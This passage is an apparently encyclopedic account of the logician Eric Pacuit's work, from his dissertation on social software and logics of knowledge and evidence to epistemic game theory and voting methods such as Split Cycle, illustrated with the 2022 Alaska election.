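# Eric Pacuit: from logic and formal epistemology to social choice for AI

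## Training in New York and the dissertation on social procedures, to 2005

Eric Pacuit is a logician and professor of philosophy at the University of Maryland, where he has been in the philosophy department since 2012, as Stairs (2024) notes in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?*. He works on modal logic (the logic of notions such as knowledge, belief and necessity), the foundations of game theory, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences or judgments into one collective choice. In 2024 he and eleven co-authors argued in a paper that social choice theory should guide AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and when those judgments conflict, some rule has to combine them into one target for the model. By then Pacuit had spent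 about twenty years studying such rules and what the people subject to them know. That summer he taught two courses at a European summer school for logicians, one on the semantics of modal logic and the other on social choice and machine learning, as the University of Maryland reported in *Eric teaching at ESSLLI* (2024).

Pacuit studied mathematics and computer science before he turned to philosophy. His Coursera biography lists a master's degree in mathematics from Case Western Reserve University and a doctorate in computer science from the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. He completed the doctorate in 2005 with a dissertation, *Topics in Social Software*, written under the logician and computer scientist Rohit Parikh. In the acknowledgements he thanks his mother, who taught him mathematics in eighth grade, his father, who coached him in mathematics in junior high, and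 his grandmother, who taught both of his parents mathematics in high school. The committee included the logicians Melvin Fitting and Sergei Artemov, the philosopher Horacio Arló-Costa, and Steven Brams, a political scientist who studies voting and fair division. Two of the dissertation's worked cases, one on dividing goods and one on opinion polls, come from Brams's books.

### Procedures as programs

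"Social software" was Parikh's name for a research programme. In *Social software*, Parikh (2002) proposed that researchers construct and verify social procedures as systematically as computer scientists construct and verify programs. Such procedures include elections, methods for cutting a cake fairly, the steps by which a student drops a class, and the routine by which news of a patient's condition reaches the doctor. Unlike computers, the people who carry out these procedures have preferences, and beliefs about one another, and a procedure that ignores them may fail even if everyone understands the rules. This limit to the analogy shapes the whole dissertation.

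Pacuit divides the programme into three tasks: modelling social situations, working out what it means for a social procedure to be correct (and proving that a given one is), and designing new procedures. He writes mostly about modelling, but one of his examples, the judgment of Solomon, shows why the other two are needed. Two women claim a baby, the king threatens to cut it in half, and the true mother reveals herself by giving up her claim. In 1989 Glazer and Ma pointed out that the false mother could have said the same thing, and Solomon would have learned nothing. They repaired the procedure by adding payments.

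A longer example is adjusted winner, a method Brams and Alan Taylor developed for dividing goods between two people. Each person distributes 100 points among the goods.

| Good | Ann's values | Bob's values | Ann's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 25 | 50 | 39 |

Each good goes at first to whoever bid more for it. With honest bids Ann gets A and B, worth 75 to her, and Bob gets C, worth 50 to him. To even things out Ann hands over A, which leaves her with 65 points and Bob with 55. She is still ahead, so she must give up part of B too. If she keeps a fraction *p* of it, equality requires 65*p* = 100 − 45*p*. That makes *p* about 0.91, and each of them ends with 59.09 points. (Pacuit calls this division efficient, which is not quite right. Had Ann kept A and given up about 23 per cent of B, both would have had 60.2 points, and adjusted winner in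 its standard form makes the transfers in that order. The point of the example survives the correction.)

Suppose that Ann knows Bob's values but he does not know hers. She reports 6, 55 and 39 for A, B and C, so she starts with 61 points to Bob's 50. Transferring A to Bob gives them 55 each, and the procedure stops. Ann gets all of B, which is really worth 65 to her, while Bob gets A and C, worth 55 to him. Brams and Taylor argue that Ann does better to report honestly unless she is certain both that her information about Bob is right and that her own preferences are private.

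Brams and Taylor had already proved that the method is efficient, satisfies both sides equally, and leaves neither envying the other. Pacuit argues that these proofs are not enough to show that an actual implementation is correct, because a procedure's correctness depends partly on what the parties know. One must also show that each party's preferences stay private, or at least that neither can exploit what it knows about the other's.

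### Knowledge from histories

Making that precise requires a theory of knowledge. The usual one in logic, which owes most to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), uses possible worlds. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out. If Bob cannot tell whether Ann values B at 65 or 55, then her value is 65 in some of the situations he cannot rule out and 55 in others, so he does not know which it is. The theory also covers knowledge about knowledge. Ann knows that Bob does not know her value if he does not know it in any situation she cannot rule out.

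Pacuit objects that the standard structures are static, whereas a procedure unfolds in time and people learn as it goes. So he builds the situations out of events, following a framework of Parikh and R. Ramanujam. In *Knowledge in strategic situations*, his survey of this work, he defines a history as a sequence of events. Each agent sees only some of these events, and the sequence of events an agent sees is that agent's local view. Two histories look alike to an agent if they give the agent the same local view. The agent knows a statement at a given moment if it is true in every possible history that looks, up to that moment, like the actual one. Suppose a man falls ill at home and his neighbour sees nothing. She does not know that he is ill, because her local view would be the same if he were well. If she then receives a message that arrives only if he is ill, she knows that he is ill,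 because the message rules out the history in which he is well.

Computer scientists already had a similar model for networks of machines, called interpreted systems. Pacuit proves that formulas keep their truth values when translated between the two models, so existing results about which axioms govern knowledge and time carry over. He acknowledges that his model adds no logical power; its advantage is that it describes people more naturally. It still has one unnatural feature of the possible-worlds approach, called logical omniscience, which means that agents automatically know every logical consequence of what they know. This is a serious idealisation in a theory meant to check whether people know enough to follow a procedure, and he leaves the problem open in his conclusion.

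### Obligations that wait for knowledge

The sick neighbour example comes from the chapter on knowledge-based obligation, which Pacuit wrote with Parikh and Eva Cogan and which became a paper in the journal *Synthese* in 2006. The chapter starts from the idea that nobody can fault an agent for failing to do something the agent did not know was needed. Jill, a physician, has no obligation to treat her neighbour Sam until his daughter Ann comes over and tells her he is ill.

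To derive this, the three assign a value to every history: 2 if Sam stays well and Jill leaves him alone, 1 if he falls ill and she treats him, 1 if she embarrasses herself by offering to treat a healthy man, and 0 if he falls ill and nobody treats him. Only the order of these values matters. An action is good at a given moment if every best continuation from that moment includes it, and an agent is obliged to perform the action if the agent *knows* that it is good. Treating Sam is good, but Jill does not know this before Ann's visit, because she cannot rule out that he is well, and in the histories where he is well, leaving him alone is best. Ann's message eliminates those histories, and in all that remain, treating him is better than not treating him.

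Ann has an obligation too. She knows that her father is ill, and in all of the model's best continuations she tells Jill. But this inference works only if Ann can count on Jill to act and Jill can count on Ann not to lie. Pacuit calls the assumption common knowledge of ethicality, meaning that everyone acts on the shared values, everyone knows that everyone does, and so on. He builds it into the model by leaving out any history in which Jill knows of the illness and does nothing. He concedes that this may look ad hoc. Stating the assumption inside the logic would have caused a problem, because Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi had shown that once a language like this one can express common knowledge, and agents forget nothing, no computable list of axioms captures all its valid formulas.

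The simple definition also fails when new information should cancel an obligation. Suppose Jill is about to inject a patient with a drug that is normally the best choice, but a nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it. Once the nurse tells her, Jill should no longer be obliged to give the drug. Under the definition, however, an obligation holds across all the histories that an agent cannot rule out. Learning only shrinks that set, so it can create obligations but never cancel them. The remedy is to rank histories by plausibility and define a weaker, default obligation that depends only on the most plausible ones. News of the allergy eliminates the ordinary histories, and Jill must then judge by the unusual ones that are left.

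All of this assumes that the agents share one scale of values, which a hospital cannot assume of its staff. Pacuit describes the hospital's task as setting up routines, rewards and punishments under which people behave as if they shared one. He raises this design problem in the chapter but mostly leaves it alone.

The next chapter, joint work with Parikh, replaces Ann's single message with a network. Each agent starts out knowing whether certain basic facts are true. In a communication graph, an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can read what the second knows without the second noticing, as one reads a website. The logic has an operator for "after some series of permitted readings". It can express, for instance, that a president who can reach a field officer only through the director of the CIA will never learn the officer's secret without the director learning it as well.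 Agents can also infer more than they read. If Jill reads "p or q" from a source who cannot find out whether q is true, she learns p.

Pacuit and Parikh prove that an algorithm can decide whether any given formula of this logic is satisfiable. Reading the same thing twice adds no information, so only finitely many histories need checking, although the number is very large. They also connect the logic to the shape of the network by showing that if one agent has a direct line to another, it can learn whatever the other knows without any given third agent learning it. They state the converse as well, which would make it possible to work out the network from the valid formulas, but they prove only the first direction, and the converse is false as worded. Even without a direct line, an agent with two separate go-betweens can always learn through one of them while the other go-between stays ignorant.

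In his final chapter, Pacuit recalls an experiment by the psychologist Alex Bavelas in which groups did worse when their members knew more. Five people each wrote down a number from 0 to 5, without talking, and tried to make the numbers add up to 17. After each attempt, some groups learned only whether they had succeeded. Others also learned the actual total, and they took longer because all the members corrected for the error at the same time.

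### Strategic voting

The dissertation's chapter on voting is about opinion polls. The chapter grew out of a conference paper, *Knowledge-Theoretic Properties of Strategic Voting*, by Chopra, Pacuit and Parikh (2004). A voting method is a rule that takes voters' ballots, usually rankings, and returns one or more winners. Pacuit defines it as a set of ballots that voters may cast and a function that tallies them, and he assumes that the function always picks a single winner. Strategic voting means submitting an insincere ballot to get an outcome one prefers. Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, a sincere voter names their favourite. Under approval voting, where voters may name as many candidates as they like, a ranking alone does not determine which ballot is sincere, because the voter must also decide how far down the ranking to approve candidates.

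The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as Chopra (2012) summarises it in *Strategic Voting and Election Season Polls*, states that no voting procedure is strategy-proof, so there will always be situations in which some voter gains by misrepresenting their preferences. (The full statement requires at least three possible winners and excludes dictatorship.) The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find such an opportunity, and Chopra and two colleagues focused on this gap. They argue that voters will not strategize unless they know that a strategic vote is called for and which one, and this requires knowing how the others will vote. In the American presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because polls indicated that Nader could not win and that Gore might lose. Polls in effect turn one election into several rounds, of which only the last counts.

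The dissertation includes an example with 100 voters, four candidates and plurality voting. After each poll, a group of like-minded voters switches to a candidate it prefers to the current leader if adding the group's votes to that candidate's would exceed the leader's total.

| Group size | True ranking | Poll 1 | Poll 2 | Poll 3 | Poll 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | W, Z, X, Y | W | W | Z | W |
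| 30 | X, W, Y, Z | X | X | X | X |
| 15 | Y, X, Z, W | Y | X | X | X |
| 8 | Z, W, X, Y | Z | Z | W | Z |
| 7 | Y, W, X, Z | Y | Y | W | W |
| Leader | | W (40) | X (45) | X (45) | W (47) |

After the second poll, the two smallest groups switch to W while W's 40 supporters switch to Z, because each group is responding to the others' previous ballots. After the fourth poll, nobody has a reason to switch. W is the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate in one-to-one majority comparisons, and Pacuit takes the example as a sign that polls can help voters reach a rational outcome. The example is weak evidence for this, because W led the first poll and honest voting would have elected W anyway. The chapter also reports an earlier, more pessimistic result by Brams and Peter Fishburn. If voters respond to a poll by switching to whichever of its top two candidates they prefer,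 a Condorcet winner outside the top two always loses.

The chapter's main theorem is that, with three or more candidates, for any voting method there are preferences from which voters keep switching their ballots from round to round forever. If the switching always stopped, the whole series of polls could be treated as a single new voting method, and that method would be strategy-proof, which is impossible by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This argument may be too quick. When the switching stops, no voter can gain by changing a ballot while the others keep theirs, but it does not follow that no voter could have gained by acting on feigned preferences from the beginning. To get from the first claim to the second, Pacuit relies on "some obvious conditions" that he does not list.

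His example of endless switching does not depend on the proof. Forty voters rank three candidates P, Q, R; thirty rank them Q, R, P; thirty rank them R, P, Q. Each group switches from its favourite to its second choice when its last choice is winning, and switches back once its favourite has a chance. P leads the first poll, then R leads twice, then Q twice, then P twice, and so on without end. A majority cycle underlies this switching, with majorities preferring P to Q (70 to 30), Q to R (70 to 30) and R to P (60 to 40). Such cycles became central to Pacuit's later work on voting with Wesley Holliday.

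In *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (2018), Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine credit the 2004 paper with what is, to their knowledge, the first link between epistemic logic (the logic of what agents know and believe) and voting. They also make more precise its claim that a voter must know both that a strategic vote is called for and which one. A voter may know that an insincere ballot would help her but not know which one to cast, because different ballots would help in the different situations she considers possible. They also model what voters know about one another's knowledge, which the polling model leaves out. They describe elections in which the true preferences and the preferences the strategic voter considers possible are the same, but her best insincere ballot differs because the other voters are uncertain about different things.

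## Logics of knowledge and reasoning in games, 2005 to the late 2010s

After his doctorate, Pacuit moved to the University of Amsterdam to work with the logician Johan van Benthem at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. A National Science Foundation fellowship funded fifteen months there. According to the award abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, his project was to develop a formal framework for verifying social procedures, with special attention to the flow of information. In spring 2006 he taught a master's course on social software. The syllabus, *CAPUT Logic, Language and Information* (Pacuit, 2006), lists several puzzles as possible paper topics, including a paradox about belief. He published an article on that paradox the next year.

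Pacuit next taught philosophy and computer science at Stanford from 2007 to 2009, including a course with the AI researcher Yoav Shoham called "Can Machines Know? Can Machines Feel?" In 2009 he moved to Tilburg in the Netherlands, where he led a project funded by a Vidi grant from the Dutch research council. According to its website, *A Formal Analysis of Social Procedures* (Tilburg Center for Logic and Philosophy of Science), the project ran from April 2009 to December 2014 and studied procedures carried out by "rational and not-so rational agents". He taught a course on logic and AI at Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2011 and began teaching at Maryland in spring 2012. The dates of these posts come from an old version of his teaching page.

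Pacuit directed the North American Summer School in Logic, Language and Information at the University of Maryland in June 2014. The university made him an associate professor with tenure in autumn 2018, according to its *ARHU Faculty Earn Promotion and Tenure* (2018), and a full professor in 2024, according to its *Eric, Paolo, Harjit and Dan Blair promoted* (2024). His outdated Coursera biography still lists him as an assistant professor.

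### Two accounts of changing knowledge

In his dissertation Pacuit had modelled knowledge with histories of events. Van Benthem and others in Amsterdam used a different system, dynamic epistemic logic, and in 2006 van Benthem and Pacuit published a first comparison, *The Tree of Knowledge in Action*. (PhilPeople wrongly dates this paper and a later one on evidence to 1998. Philosophie.ch has the correct years, 2006 and 2012.) *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (2008), by van Benthem, Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Pacuit, gave a fuller comparison and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* in 2009.

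In epistemic temporal logic, the framework of the dissertation, a model contains every history that the process allows (this set is the protocol) and specifies which histories look alike to each agent. Dynamic epistemic logic starts from a single moment, with a set of possible states and a specification of which states look alike to each agent. A separate, small model lists the events that may be happening, the condition under which each can occur, and which events look alike to each agent. Pairing each state with each event that can occur in it produces a new model, which represents what the agents know afterwards. Two pairs look alike to an agent if both their states and their events do.

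The simplest event is a public announcement, a true statement that everyone hears and that everyone knows everyone hears. It eliminates the states in which the statement is false. Some announcements become false once they are made. For example, "it is raining and you do not know it" may be true when someone tells you, but afterwards you know that it is raining. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, studies such self-refuting statements, building on work by Thomas Icard and Wesley Holliday, Pacuit's later co-author on voting.

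A series of updates produces a branching set of histories, which connects the two frameworks. One of the paper's examples has four states and three statements, P, Q and R. The protocol only allows a speaker to announce P and then either Q or R. The table shows what happens to a hearer who at first cannot tell any of the states apart.

| State | True statements | After P | After P, then Q | After P, then R |
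|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | P, Q | possible | possible | ruled out |
| t | P, Q, R | possible | possible | possible |
| u | P, R | possible | ruled out | possible |
| v | Q, R | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Suppose the actual state is t. All three statements are true, but the hearer can never learn all three, because either s or u always remains possible. The speaker also cannot open with R, even though R is true. In standard public announcement logic, a speaker may announce any truth, and one announcement can always replace two. Announcing P and then Q has the same effect as announcing "P, and Q will be true once I have announced P". Under this protocol, the speaker may make the two announcements but not the combined one, so one announcement can no longer always replace two. Logicians normally prove that the axioms for announcements are complete by translating every formula into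 one about knowledge alone. That method does not work here, because what is true and what people know no longer determine what a speaker may say, so the four authors found new axioms and a new completeness proof.

They also allow the protocol to differ from state to state, so a hearer can learn more than the content of an announcement. In another of their examples, R is true in both states, but a speaker may announce it only in the one state where Q is true. A hearer who is told R can therefore conclude that Q is true.

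Updates cannot generate every set of histories. The paper's main theorem characterises the ones they can generate, largely by what the agents remember and notice:

- Agents always know how many events have taken place (synchronicity).
- If two histories look alike to an agent now, they already looked alike before their last events (perfect recall).
- If an agent has ever been unable to tell two events apart, those events never help her to separate histories that looked alike before (no miracles).

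When the same protocol applies everywhere, an event that can occur in one history must also be able to occur in any other history in which the basic facts and the agents' knowledge are the same. In addition, the basic facts must not change.

In *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel dispute how others had interpreted this result. They argue that synchronicity comes from the translation van Benthem and his co-authors chose, not from dynamic epistemic logic itself. Suppose one agent learns something in a conversation that a second agent cannot hear. If the second agent sees the conversation, he knows that some event has occurred. If he does not see it, he may not notice that anything has happened. The same event model fits both cases. Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel offer an alternative translation for the case in which he notices nothing. The theorem still holds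 for the original translation, but their argument limits what it shows about dynamic epistemic logic.

### Conflicting evidence

Announcements in these models are always true, so an agent's information never conflicts, although real evidence often does. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) continues the trio's 2012 paper on a logic for agents whose sources may be unreliable and may contradict one another.

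The logic uses neighbourhood semantics. In the possible-worlds account, an agent who believes two things also believes their conjunction, because each state comes with one set of states that she considers possible. In neighbourhood semantics, each state comes with a collection of sets. In this logic, each set is a piece of evidence that the actual state lies in it. The agent has evidence for a statement if it is true at every state in at least one of these sets. She can therefore have evidence for a statement and evidence for its negation without having evidence for a contradiction.

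Belief requires her to combine the evidence. The three authors define a scenario as a collection of pieces of evidence that fit together and to which she cannot add another piece without losing consistency. She believes what is true in every state that some scenario leaves open. Suppose she wants to know the day of a meeting next week:

- A colleague tells her that it is on Monday or Tuesday.
- An email narrows it down to Tuesday, Wednesday or Friday.
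- A calendar entry points to Wednesday or Thursday.

What the colleague said contradicts the calendar, but each is compatible with the email. Combining the email with what the colleague said leaves Tuesday as the only possible day, and combining it with the calendar leaves Wednesday. She therefore believes that the meeting is on Tuesday or Wednesday, although no single source supports this. She has direct evidence for what her colleague told her but does not believe it.

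The evidence also orders the states by plausibility. A state w is at least as plausible as a state v if every piece of evidence that allows v also allows w. Tuesday is more plausible than Monday, since the colleague allows both and the email allows only Tuesday. Tuesday and Wednesday are not comparable, because each is allowed by a source that excludes the other.

van Benthem and colleagues also study models in which belief and plausibility are given separately and need only cohere with the evidence. They prove that every such model is the image, under a mapping that preserves the truth of formulas, of one in which the evidence determines everything, and they give complete axioms for several versions of the logic. All sources count equally in it, and so do all numbers of sources. Because the model records only which sets of states the evidence picks out, a hundred colleagues who say "Monday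 or Tuesday" have no more influence than one. The authors note that one could add trust in particular sources, but they do not pursue it.

Pacuit later wrote a textbook on the semantics, *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic* (2017).

### A paradox about beliefs and assumptions

When the object of belief is another person's beliefs, a model may be unable to contain every belief that its language can describe. The game theorist Adam Brandenburger and the logician H. Jerome Keisler showed this with a paradox for two people. It turns on the word "assume", which here means to hold something as one's strongest belief, the one from which all one's other beliefs follow. They consider this description:

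*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. Whether she does believe it is wrong then has no consistent answer. If she does, she can see that his assumption is right, because she is aware of her own beliefs, and so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not, then what she takes Bob to assume about her is false, and she can see that too, so she does believe it is wrong. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) puts the second half more loosely, moving from "Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong" to "Ann believes that it is correct". That would not follow for someone with no opinion, but it follows for Ann because she is aware of her own beliefs.

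The argument can also be stated briefly in symbols, following Abramsky and Zvesper's *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010). Let *R*(*x*) be the set of Bob's states that Ann considers possible in state *x*, and let *S*(*y*) be the set of Ann's states that Bob considers possible in state *y*. In state *y*, Bob *believes* a property of Ann if *S*(*y*) is contained in the set of states with that property, and *assumes* it if the two sets are equal. Let *D* be the set of Ann's states *x* that are not in *S*(*y*) for any *y* in *R*(*x*). In these states, Ann believes that Bob is wrong about her.

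Suppose that Ann is in state *x*, where she considers at least one *y* possible, and believes that Bob assumes *D*. Then *S*(*y*) = *D* for every *y* in *R*(*x*). If *x* is in *D*, then *x* is outside every such *S*(*y*), and so outside *D*. If *x* is not in *D*, then *x* is in some such *S*(*y*), and so in *D*. Both cases are contradictory. Replacing "assumes" with "believes" removes the contradiction, because Bob may then also believe other things, and one of those may be his mistake.

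This matters because game theorists sometimes want a model that contains every belief the players could have. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model can contain a state for every possible assumption if the assumptions include everything expressible about the model in first-order logic. Models that are complete in this sense do exist for some more limited languages.

*Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler Paradox* (2007) recasts the argument in modal logic. A player believes a statement if it is true in every state the player considers possible, which an ordinary modal operator can express. To assume the statement, the player must also consider possible every state in which it is true, and expressing that requires a second kind of operator. Pacuit shows that the paradox becomes a theorem of a hybrid logic, a modal logic with names for individual states. He also gives a complete set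 of axioms for belief and assumption together, a problem Brandenburger and Keisler had left open. The paper identifies the logical principles behind the impossibility but does not remove it.

Logicians still disagree about what kind of paradox it is. Yamada compares it with statements like "it is raining and I do not believe it". Such a statement can be true, and showing that nobody can believe it requires supposing that people are both consistent and aware of their own beliefs. In the formal version of the paradox, consistency alone prevents Ann from believing that Bob makes the assumption in question.

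### What a game leaves open

Epistemic game theory studies games through what the players know and believe about one another's choices, information and rationality. Pacuit wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on it, *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), with the philosopher Olivier Roy. A description of a game usually lists the players, their options and their payoffs. The epistemic approach adds a model of the players' beliefs and asks which choices are rational given those beliefs. A small game shows why the beliefs matter. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

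| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Up | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann plays Down | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bob does better with Left whatever Ann does. Ann gets 1 for certain if she plays Down, while her expected payoff from Up is twice the probability that Bob plays Left. She should therefore play Up only if she thinks that probability is at least one half, so her choice depends on her beliefs about Bob as well as on the payoffs. If she believes that he is rational, she expects Left and plays Up. If she suspects that he is careless or has misread the rules, Down may be her rational choice, even if he is in fact rational.

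In *Substantive Assumptions in Interaction* (2013), Roy and Pacuit define a substantive assumption as a contingent assumption about what players know and believe about each other's choices and information. Ann's belief that Bob is rational is one example. Someone who predicts that Ann will play Up has made such an assumption, perhaps without noticing. Roy and Pacuit show that one can compare models formally by how much they assume, and that some models have no substantive assumptions. This is consistent with the Brandenburger–Keisler result, because how complete a model can be depends on which beliefs its language can express.

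Roy and Pacuit then asked where the players' beliefs come from. *A Dynamic Analysis of Interactive Rationality* (2016) treats these beliefs as the end point of a process in which players repeatedly respond to information about what the others might do. In the game above, Ann and Bob begin by considering all four outcomes. Bob has no reason to play Right, so they eliminate it. Ann then has no reason to play Down, so only Up and Left remain, and further reasoning changes nothing. As with the successive opinion polls in the dissertation, a series of responses may never settle down, so Roy and Pacuit examine the conditions under which it does.

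None of this is a theory of how people actually play. In an earlier paper on games with mistaken and changing beliefs (2008), Pacuit and Benedikt Löwe thought that logic might help to simulate and understand human behaviour in restricted areas, but they did not think it was the sole answer to questions about that behaviour.

### Ability and agreement

At Maryland, Pacuit also worked on the logic of agency with his colleague John Horty. Their paper *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017) concerns a family of logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", which describe what an agent brings about but usually leave out which kind of action she performs. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and Ann wins if she bets on the side facing up. One of her two bets will win, so in one sense she is able to win, but she does not know which bet it is. Horty and Pacuit add types of action, such as betting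 on heads, so that the logic can also express the kind of ability she lacks, which requires one type of action that would succeed in every situation she cannot rule out. The 2004 paper on polls had made a similar point about voters, who need to know which insincere ballot would help them. Pacuit's *Choice-Driven Counterfactuals* (2021) combines this logic of agency with a standard logic of "what if" statements, for cases in which the answer depends on how people would be expected to choose.

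Pacuit continued to work on knowledge and belief after voting became his main subject. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) generalises a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 about people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different private information. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

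This follows from averaging. Common knowledge gives a set of states within which everyone's information rules out all states outside the set. Each person's possible information therefore divides the set into separate parts, and the probability of an event on the whole set is a weighted average of its probabilities on those parts. If Ann's probability for the event is 0.7 on each of her parts and Bob's is 0.6 on each of his, their averages over the whole set are also 0.7 and 0.6. But they started from the same probabilities, so they must give the event the same probability on that set, which is a contradiction.

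Common knowledge is a demanding condition, and other researchers had already relaxed it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with belief to at least some degree *p*, and Zvika Neeman later sharpened their result. Under the corresponding form of common belief, Ann's and Bob's probabilities can differ by at most 1 − *p*, or 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Pacuit and Yang ask how much of probability theory this argument needs. They replace probabilities with plausibility values, which need not be numbers and may not all be comparable. The original proof multiplies conditional probabilities, and they give another that avoids explicit multiplication. Each proof suggests a different way to extend the theorem to people whose beliefs are not represented by probabilities.

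## Voting theory and the work with Wesley Holliday, to 2026

In his dissertation, Pacuit studied what voters need to know before they can vote strategically. His later work on voting is mostly about which method a group should use. He surveyed the options in *Voting Methods* (2011, revised 2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In June 2012 he taught a course on the subject at the North American summer school for logicians. His slides, *Social Choice Theory for Logicians* (2012), begin with an example from Brams and Fishburn in which 21 voters rank four candidates.

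| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality voting elects A with eight first places, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, elects B with 44 points to C's 38. Pacuit offered his students four ways to compare such methods: how easy they are to use, whether they lead to different outcomes in practice, how much they require of voters, and which general principles, or axioms, they satisfy. Much of his work since then has been about axioms.

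### Early papers with Holliday

Wesley Holliday is a philosopher and logician at the University of California, Berkeley. The usual theorems on strategic voting assume that a voter knows how everyone else will vote and which voting method will be used. The 2004 paper on polls relaxed the first assumption, and *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit 2019) relaxed the second. In the 2019 paper, the voter knows only that the method belongs to a certain set. An insincere ballot is a *sure* manipulation if it improves the outcome for her under every method in the set. It is *safe* if it improves the outcome under at least one method and worsens it under none, and *expected* if it is more likely to improve the outcome than to worsen it.

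Suppose one of the six voters who rank C first in the table knows only that the method is plurality or Borda. If she moves B above C, plurality produces a tie between A and B, which she prefers to a win for A, and Borda still elects B. So her insincere ballot is safe but not sure. It is no longer safe if the set also includes a method that elects Condorcet winners, because C would lose to B by 11 to 10 and B would become the Condorcet winner. She might still take the risk if she thought plurality was the most likely method.

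In a computer search over 11 voting methods, Holliday and Pacuit found cases in which uncertainty about the method reduces or removes the incentive to vote insincerely. They thought it implausible to keep voters uncertain in a political election, but the chair of a hiring committee might choose a method in advance and reveal it after the vote. In the acknowledgements, they thank the audience of a seminar held at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in May 2019, five years before the alignment paper.

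*Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) goes back to the founding result of social choice theory. *Social Choice*, Holliday's list of his papers in the field, places it in a special journal issue in memory of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow considered rules that turn the rankings of finitely many voters into a single ranking for the group. With three or more candidates, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

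- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- If every voter ranks x above y, so does the group (Pareto).
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA).
- There is no voter whose preferences the group always adopts (non-dictatorship).

A common proof, set out in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do. By Pareto, the whole electorate is decisive. Suppose a decisive coalition is split into two parts. The first part ranks the candidates x, y, z, the second ranks them z, x, y, and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. The coalition agrees on x over y, so the group must too, and it must then rank either x above z or z above y. Only the first part prefers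 x to z, and only the second prefers z to y, so one of them has prevailed against all the other voters. By IIA, it would prevail on that pair wherever voters placed the third candidate, and a further lemma extends its power to every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive coalition of one voter, who is a dictator. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Holliday and Pacuit analysed this kind of reasoning in detail, using coalitions with different grades of decisiveness.

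### The Alaska election

According to Stairs, Pacuit's favourite example of a bad result is Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Alaska used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. These are the state's counts, to the nearest thousand.

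| | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places | 76,000 | 59,000 | 54,000 |
| After Begich's elimination | 91,000 | 86,000 | – |

On the same ballots, Begich beat Peltola head-to-head by about 88,000 to 79,000 and Palin by about 101,000 to 64,000. He was the Condorcet winner, but he was eliminated first. Palin was a spoiler because Begich would have won without her if the other rankings had stayed the same, but with her in the race both lost.

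The standard test for such effects is independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Removing one of a set of clones should not change whether a candidate outside the set wins. Instant runoff passes this test, but the test does not apply to the Alaska election, because thousands of voters ranked Peltola between the two Republicans. In *Split Cycle* (2020), Holliday and Pacuit proposed another criterion, immunity to spoilers. If x would win without y, and more voters prefer x to y than the reverse, then x and y must not both lose when y runs. Instant runoff fails this criterion in Alaska, with Begich as x and Palin as y.

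### Split Cycle

Electing the Condorcet winner would have settled Alaska, but some elections have none. Suppose 23 voters submit these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The majority margin of A over B is the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, a margin of 1; B beats C by 13 to 10, a margin of 3; and C beats A by 15 to 8, a margin of 7. Every candidate loses to another, so this is a majority cycle.

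Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has 6 first-place votes to A's 8 and B's 9. Four of C's ballots then go to A and two to B, so A wins 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.

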